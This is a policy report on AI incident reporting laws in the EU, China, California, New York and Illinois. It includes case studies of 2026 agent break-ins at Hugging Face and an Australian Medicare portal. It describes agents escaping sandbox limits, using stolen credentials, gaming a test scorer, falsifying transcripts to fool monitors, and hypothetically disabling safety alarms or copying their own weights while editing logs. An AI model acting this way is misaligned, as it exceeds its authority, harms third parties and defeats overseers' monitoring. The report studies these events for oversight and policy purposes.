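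None of this has much practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably go mostly unused until then.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone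 with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, focus on what a model produces. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to regulators. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days, but the Chinese rules have a different purpose. They could require a report if a chatbot produced a banned political statement, but would not clearly require one if a model deceived its own developer without producing illegal content or breaching a network.

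### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois later copied its definition of a critical safety incident.

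A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights are stolen therefore has nothing to report under this category until someone uses them to hurt a person. By then the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft, because the stolen model runs on somebody else's computers.

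The next category is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
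- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. It is less clear whether the actual harm has to pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The more natural reading is that it does, though a smaller disaster could arguably also show a catastrophic risk becoming real.

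Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The damage would also fall short of the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so developers have to decide for themselves whether it has occurred.

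Deception is the only category that does not require harm, but it has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
4. The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

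A model that deceives a customer does not meet the first condition. Neither does a model that openly ignores a restriction, since it has not deceived anyone. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think the last condition is the hardest to satisfy. They point out that autonomous hacking could make a model's actions more damaging, but so could most improvements in AI. SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase, or how large an increase must be to count as material.

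### The definitions applied to two invented events

A water company uses an agent built on a frontier model to control the chlorine in its supply. An alarm keeps interrupting the agent's work, so the agent switches the alarm off, although nobody told it to. A pump later sticks, and 12 people go to hospital with serious injuries.

The developer has to report the incident only if it was a loss of control, because nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, the 12 injuries were far below the threshold of 50, and the agent did not deceive its developer. The water company arguably lost control when the agent disabled a safety alarm on its own initiative. But a developer that preferred not to report could reasonably reply that staff were able to stop the agent at any time and that a faulty pump caused the injuries.

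The European definition is much easier to apply here, because it covers injuries that the AI led to either "directly or indirectly". If the system counted as high-risk, as the safety controls of a water supply likely would, its provider would have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone died. But the provider might be the firm that built the water-control software rather than the developer of the model inside it.

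The other event is a near miss. A developer is using an unreleased model to write code when the model starts copying its own weights to an outside server and edits a log to hide the transfer. An engineer notices the unusual traffic and cuts the connection before the copy is complete.

California's SB 53 probably requires the developer to report this incident. The model edited the log to deceive its developer and defeat monitoring, and it did so during ordinary work, not a test. The developer could argue that a failed attempt did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. But SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and it's hard to think of more direct evidence of that risk than a model secretly copying itself.

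Small changes to the story can change whether the developer must report. If the model leaves the log alone and uses a connection that nobody monitors, the developer can say that there was no deception, even though the weights came just as close to leaving. A human intruder copying all the weights and getting away with them is arguably the most dangerous version, but it falls most clearly outside the law. The developer has no duty to report it because no model has deceived anyone and nobody has been hurt yet.

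The 24-hour deadline doesn't help in these cases because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents and also pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What California receives and does with it

A report to California under SB 53 needs only four items: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may choose whether to send an amended report, whereas an American maker of medical devices must send an update. SB 53 does not require a developer to find the cause of a particular incident or show that it has corrected the problem, although large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they respond to incidents.

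Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. It may also review reports from the public, which it accepts through a portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The law gives the Office no power of its own to demand documents or inspect developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be fined. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under SB 53 if they fail to.

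Critical safety incident reports filed under California's SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to obtain them. Companies still have less protection than American pilots who report to NASA, because SB 53 has no safe harbour that would stop the Attorney General from using a company's report against it.

The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not provide for sharing them with other developers. From 2027 the Office must also write an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. There are so few frontier developers that the Office may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep them anonymous. Competitors could therefore remain unaware of a hazard that one company had reported, much as TWA's pilots did not know about United's near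 miss at Dulles.

California has two other ways to learn of dangers before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 also protects employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers dangers that have not yet caused harm, so such an employee could be free to disclose a theft of weights that the company had no duty to report.

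### How New York and Illinois changed the duty

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, originally proposed the same 15-day reporting deadline as California. Legislators got it cut to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also changed when the reporting period starts. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred.

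This could matter more than the shorter deadline. After the invented chlorine accident, a developer in California could spend a month deciding whether it had lost control of its model, then argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of that month. In New York, the developer would find it much harder to justify waiting for its lawyers to agree. AECL's insistence that the Therac-25 could not have burned anyone illustrates why the duty should depend on the facts a company has, as well as on its conclusions.

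The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the state's regulator to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident. California's SB 53 requires officials to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

Illinois followed in July 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois also requires annual audits of large developers by independent third parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says the audits start in 2028 and that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer.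 Neither California's law nor New York's requires independent audits, which might find incidents that a company had missed or chosen not to report.

### The case for narrow triggers

SB 53 was meant to be modest. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly described an earlier draft as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The draft set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, and legislators later lowered it to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

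One practical reason to keep the reporting trigger narrow is to limit how many reports officials have to read. The FDA has missed patterns in its medical device reports. Developers' automated monitoring also produces many alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues note that sorting real incidents from false alarms takes staff considerable effort. If a law required developers to report any unexpected behaviour, they might send the state every doubtful case to be safe, and officials could miss a serious one.

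A report also creates legal risk for the company that sends it. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but a court may still be able to order the company to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. If the duty to report is broad and vague, the company risks a fine for misjudging a borderline case. Some triggers, such as bodily injury, give a company's lawyers something definite to look for, but "deceptive techniques" and "loss of control" do not.

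### The case against them

Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, argue that if the only reportable events involve mass casualties or enormous damage, governments will already know about them. They wrote just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report of the break-in.

They also find the deception category circular, because a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, and reporting is supposed to bring that information out. They consider the threshold far too high for a report that requires little more than a date and a short description, and would save the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

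In SB 53, the California Legislature found that timely reporting will help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. A reporting duty that usually arises only after an injury is poorly suited to that purpose. It also excludes most near misses, which other industries rely on to learn.

To address the problem of too many reports, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers send a simple notice while they deal with an incident and a fuller account afterwards, and combine less serious events in periodic reports. This would reduce the work for companies, but government staff would still have to decide which notices to follow up. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat that sorting as one of the main decisions still to be made. They also conclude that the state will need to make sure it receives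 enough information about serious incidents.

The argument for a narrow trigger is much weaker for theft of model weights than for "unexpected behaviour", which is far harder to define and happens all the time. Theft is fairly easy to define and presumably rare, so California could require a report of every confirmed theft, even when no one is injured, and still receive few reports.

Changing the trigger would not help with incidents that a developer never notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore look safer than a careful competitor, as with car crashes.

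## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to be reported

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a health statistics website run by the Australian government and into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do either. Hugging Face detected its break-in within days and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Australian government did not notice the break-in to its website and learned of it from OpenAI twelve weeks later.

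The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The Australian dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
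| Victim detects it | By 13 July | Never |
| OpenAI detects it | 19–20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public report | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the government |
| From break-in to OpenAI's notice | 9 days | 84 days |
| From break-in to first public report | 5 days | 98 days |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

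OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

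The agents reached the internet, found Hugging Face login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, and used them to get further into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. It had already reported the attack to the police. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It used a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

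The two companies then worked out the connection in stages:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company.
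4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its August report, the team had been alerted to the agents' later actions against OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack had ended. A reader of the July announcement alone could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack by itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have found out about the attack only when Hugging Face recognised the server's name.

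### The warnings OpenAI had already received

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. The August report describes three occasions:

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and getting forbidden access to the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
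| 5 July | Agents had given themselves administrator access to a shared service and overloaded it | Staff rebuilt the service and fixed the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, although its responders had identified one eight days earlier. At the Canadian cancer clinic, staff had likewise recorded the overdose promptly, but the information took 18 days to reach senior managers.

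OpenAI's repair in July resembled AECL's new switches on the Therac-25. It closed the route OpenAI knew about but did not remove the wider hazard of agents with hacking skills sharing a service connected to the internet. The agents used a different flaw to get back online by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

These were near misses, as aviation and medicine use the term. On 26 May, agents even used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack. But if OpenAI had understood the episode and told Hugging Face at the time, both companies would have had about six weeks to prepare.

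### What the outside investigators were allowed to see

METR published its request for independent investigations of serious agent misbehaviour on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The Decoder lists the access that METR said a thorough investigation would need, which can be compared with what it got:

| What METR asked for in general | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
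| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

The transcripts were valuable because they included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working out what to do, whereas a victim can see only what an attacker does. METR found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Their stated reasons were that it would help the group's attempts to cheat and that they wanted to help their peers. Before this evidence came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and a Hugging Face employee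 had told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The evidence also improved because the investigators asked for more. When they first visited, OpenAI gave them transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI eventually supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. To test the larger set's coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and checked whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

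They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which was far too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments. So they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, and that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious.

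OpenAI had considerable control over the terms. It chose the dates to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on its own network after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the redactions METR noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

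METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. Its report is unusually frank that the investigators knew harsh treatment might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but needing an invitation for future cases gives investigators a reason to be careful, and readers cannot tell from the report how much difference that made.

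OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so the review was more like Cruise's inquiry into its pedestrian crash than an NTSB accident investigation.

### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's. The reports agree about the main events but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and whether the agents managed to falsify records.

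In July, OpenAI said that the agents were trying to steal test answers. METR found that the agents had little need for the answers, because they had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the message board. However, they had read that ExploitGym also checked whether an agent found the flag by the intended method, so they expected the scorer to disqualify them. METR concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it.

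OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, includes both explanations. It calls looking up solutions online a "primary driver", but it also says that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. The disagreement is therefore partly one of emphasis, but it still affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that is trying to copy them, but not one that already has the answer and is trying to make its method look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the method, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

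The disagreement between OpenAI and METR about records is harder to resolve. Agents researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions to make it appear to the scorer that they had followed the rules. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, in which an agent ran one command but made the record show another. All the examples were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

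Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but OpenAI's report does not say so. METR saw no sign of larger falsifications, though it notes that successful ones might be hard to detect. This is a new difficulty for incident investigation, because the subject of the investigation had been trying to falsify the evidence. The Therac-25 also gave false readings, but because of faults in its design.

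### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI's summary identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour:

- **Cheating.** During training, models had received rewards for getting results in unintended ways, which made them more likely to do so again.
- **Persistence.** They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.
- **Unauthorised communication.** They left notes for one another in places where OpenAI had not meant them to communicate.
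- **Borrowed goals.** They took on objectives suggested by other agents without enough suspicion.

The most striking evidence is about persistence. For 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, yet these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited by the intended method. That is higher than 22%, but both figures can be right because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

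OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages between agents. The report's own timeline makes this less convincing. During training in May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents for it, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had generally tended to create message boards since at least May. METR adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and links to a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

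OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is a poor guide to how the system would handle a different one. An alert also has to lead to action, and on 27 June responders received one, investigated it correctly and let the test continue. To address this, OpenAI's new procedure is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

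OpenAI's report gives much less information about its own organisation than about its models. It does not explain why on-call staff thought the test could safely continue on 27 June, or why the team that saw the message board in May did not get the information to people who could act on it. The company says it is still reviewing these decisions. They would be near the centre of an investigation using Leveson's method, in which investigators ask why people's actions seemed sensible at the time. METR could not have answered such questions either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded them.

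Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the attack then lost momentum. METR could not find out why they stopped. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage was probably not a deliberate response to it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent visited an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It viewed public and non-public files and, according to TechRadar, wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

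This case is a better warning about everyday use of agents than the Hugging Face incident, although it caused much less damage. The agent was not taking a hacking test, so OpenAI's explanation for the Hugging Face incident only partly applies here.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the access on 11 August, during a review of its models' past behaviour that it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. The government had not detected it. If Hugging Face had not caught the later and larger intrusion, the Australian one might have remained unknown.

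The 98 days between the break-in and the public announcement divide into three parts:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor the government knew |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | The government had the notice but had not told the public |

OpenAI said it took 30 days because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that this was far too long and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also objected that OpenAI had sent its notice to a public mailbox that security researchers use to report weaknesses in government websites, instead of contacting the government directly.

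OpenAI's explanation is reasonable up to a point. The company was searching through records of millions of model runs, and a vague or mistaken warning could have wasted the government's time. The access was almost two months old and apparently over, so the case was less urgent than the one at Hugging Face, where attackers' credentials might still have worked. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as European makers of medical devices are allowed to do. It had contacted Hugging Face within a day of the alert, when it was still unsure what had happened. On 28 July it had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

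On 26 August, OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face attack and presented it as a way to share lessons with the industry. It had known about the Medicare access for 15 days by then, and it told Australia 15 days after publishing the account.

Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show worry within the Australian government, and delays there too. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, told the country's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. A message to a more senior official would probably have been passed on faster, which supports Albanese's complaint about the mailbox. But five days was also slow for a mailbox meant for reports of security weaknesses.

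Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident's effect was relatively minor. Early reports said that the agent might have affected three other Australian agencies, but Marles later said that its contact with their websites appeared normal. OpenAI might have been trying to settle details like these before it wrote, but Australia settled them within days of the announcement, with the help of technical information from OpenAI.

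ITPro notes that in the week before the Australian announcement, OpenAI had revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour by its agents. These disclosures came out of the same review period, and the number of reported incidents rose after the company had started looking for them. A developer that had never searched its old records would have had nothing to announce.

### Whether the law required any of these reports

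California's SB 53 was the only American state law on frontier AI incidents in force at the time. Three of its four incident categories require death, injury or enormous damage, and neither break-in is known to have caused any of these. The only remaining category is deception of the developer.

For Hugging Face, the answer depends partly on the disputed records. Agents tried to deceive OpenAI's automated scorer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not the falsification of transcripts. If METR is right that some agents altered the record, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nothing had subverted its monitoring. It could still reply that a test scorer is not a safety control, that the alterations were trivial and that they did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. The last claim would be awkward to defend because OpenAI itself described the incident as a "warning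 shot" for the world.

Arnold and Llerena's view that the law arguably did not require a report seems the safer reading. A report would have taken OpenAI little work, because its 21 July announcement already contained more than the short statement California requires. But the form also requires a developer to explain why an event qualifies. OpenAI would have had to tell the state that its model had deceived it in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe, which would have been much more damaging than anything it published voluntarily.

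The Medicare case falls more clearly outside SB 53. The agent got around the Australian government's restrictions, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

In Europe, the legal definition of a serious incident also depends on specified harms. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models fits the Hugging Face incident more closely, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline would have fallen around 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public. The way the duty applies would still be debatable if an unreleased model carried out most of a breach and a model already on the market carried out the rest.

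Ordinary criminal law may apply to both cases, but it was not written with agents in mind. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he did not believe OpenAI had acted maliciously. Australia prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence in the Medicare portal case. A prosecution could punish the access, but a ban on hacking does not by itself set a deadline for telling the victim. It may also give a company that discovers an old break-in by its own agents a reason to consult its lawyers before telling the victim.

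## Proposed AI reporting regimes compared with aviation and medical devices

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research non-profit GovAI. Between September and November 2026, GovAI, three US agencies, the Australian government and the AI developer Anthropic proposed plans for reporting AI incidents. Aviation and medicine have already tried many of the same ideas.

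### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices:

1. whether its goal is learning or accountability
2. who sends the reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, rights or security incidents
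4. how far the danger must have developed: a hazard, a situation that exposes someone to it, a near miss or actual harm
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
6. whether reporters are named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous
7. what the recipient does next, such as sharing or publishing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

These choices depend on one another. For example, few people will volunteer reports to a regulator that might fine them. An industry can also run several systems at once. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Farm workers, poison control centres and hospitals all take part in reporting pesticide poisonings, because any of them may be the first to find out about one.

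### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) work on security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The official term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". A control near miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

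A control incident doesn't require harm, so the Medicare portal break-in would count as one, not as a near miss, even though it isn't known to have hurt anyone. An agent that tried and failed to escape its test environment might be a near miss. The agent that switched off a chlorine alarm in the earlier invented example would have caused a control incident before anybody fell ill.

The word "uninstructed" excludes attacks by outsiders. If an agent obeys a command that someone hid in an email, the agencies count the agent as instructed. Which actions are "significant" is still open to dispute, because the agencies list severity scores as future work.

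According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should respond to an incident by keeping the model's weights, the versions saved during training, the network logs and a record of any actions that safeguards blocked. The logs should be time-stamped and hard to tamper with. The summary also says that people should verify the key facts, and that developers should cross-check them with AI models from outside the family under investigation. These checks would address the weakness in METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

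Developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal reporting duties, developers can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and list the systems it got into.

In November, NIST published IR 8621, a report on a workshop that more than 400 people had attended in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

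### The White House task force

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents involving unreleased models. The administration took a stricter position in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one.

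*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

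No general legal duty seems to back this demand yet. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter calls for it to examine whether to create one. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, presented the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, but the task force's recommendations are not due until February 2027.

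Accounts of that meeting differ on who might receive legal protection. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also refers to protecting infrastructure companies that come forward. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, Bloomberg's version would protect OpenAI, while Geller's would protect Hugging Face.

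Even if Congress created a duty to report AI incidents, it could take years to work. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Plans from Australia, GovAI and Anthropic

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government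 has not yet defined an incident, set a deadline or decided which companies the law will cover.

On the same day, the government released and accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare portal break-in. One was to consider requiring reports, within set deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. The review also recommended exploring legal protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

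GovAI's brief, published in September, recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
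7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons

Several of these would address problems in the Hugging Face case. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

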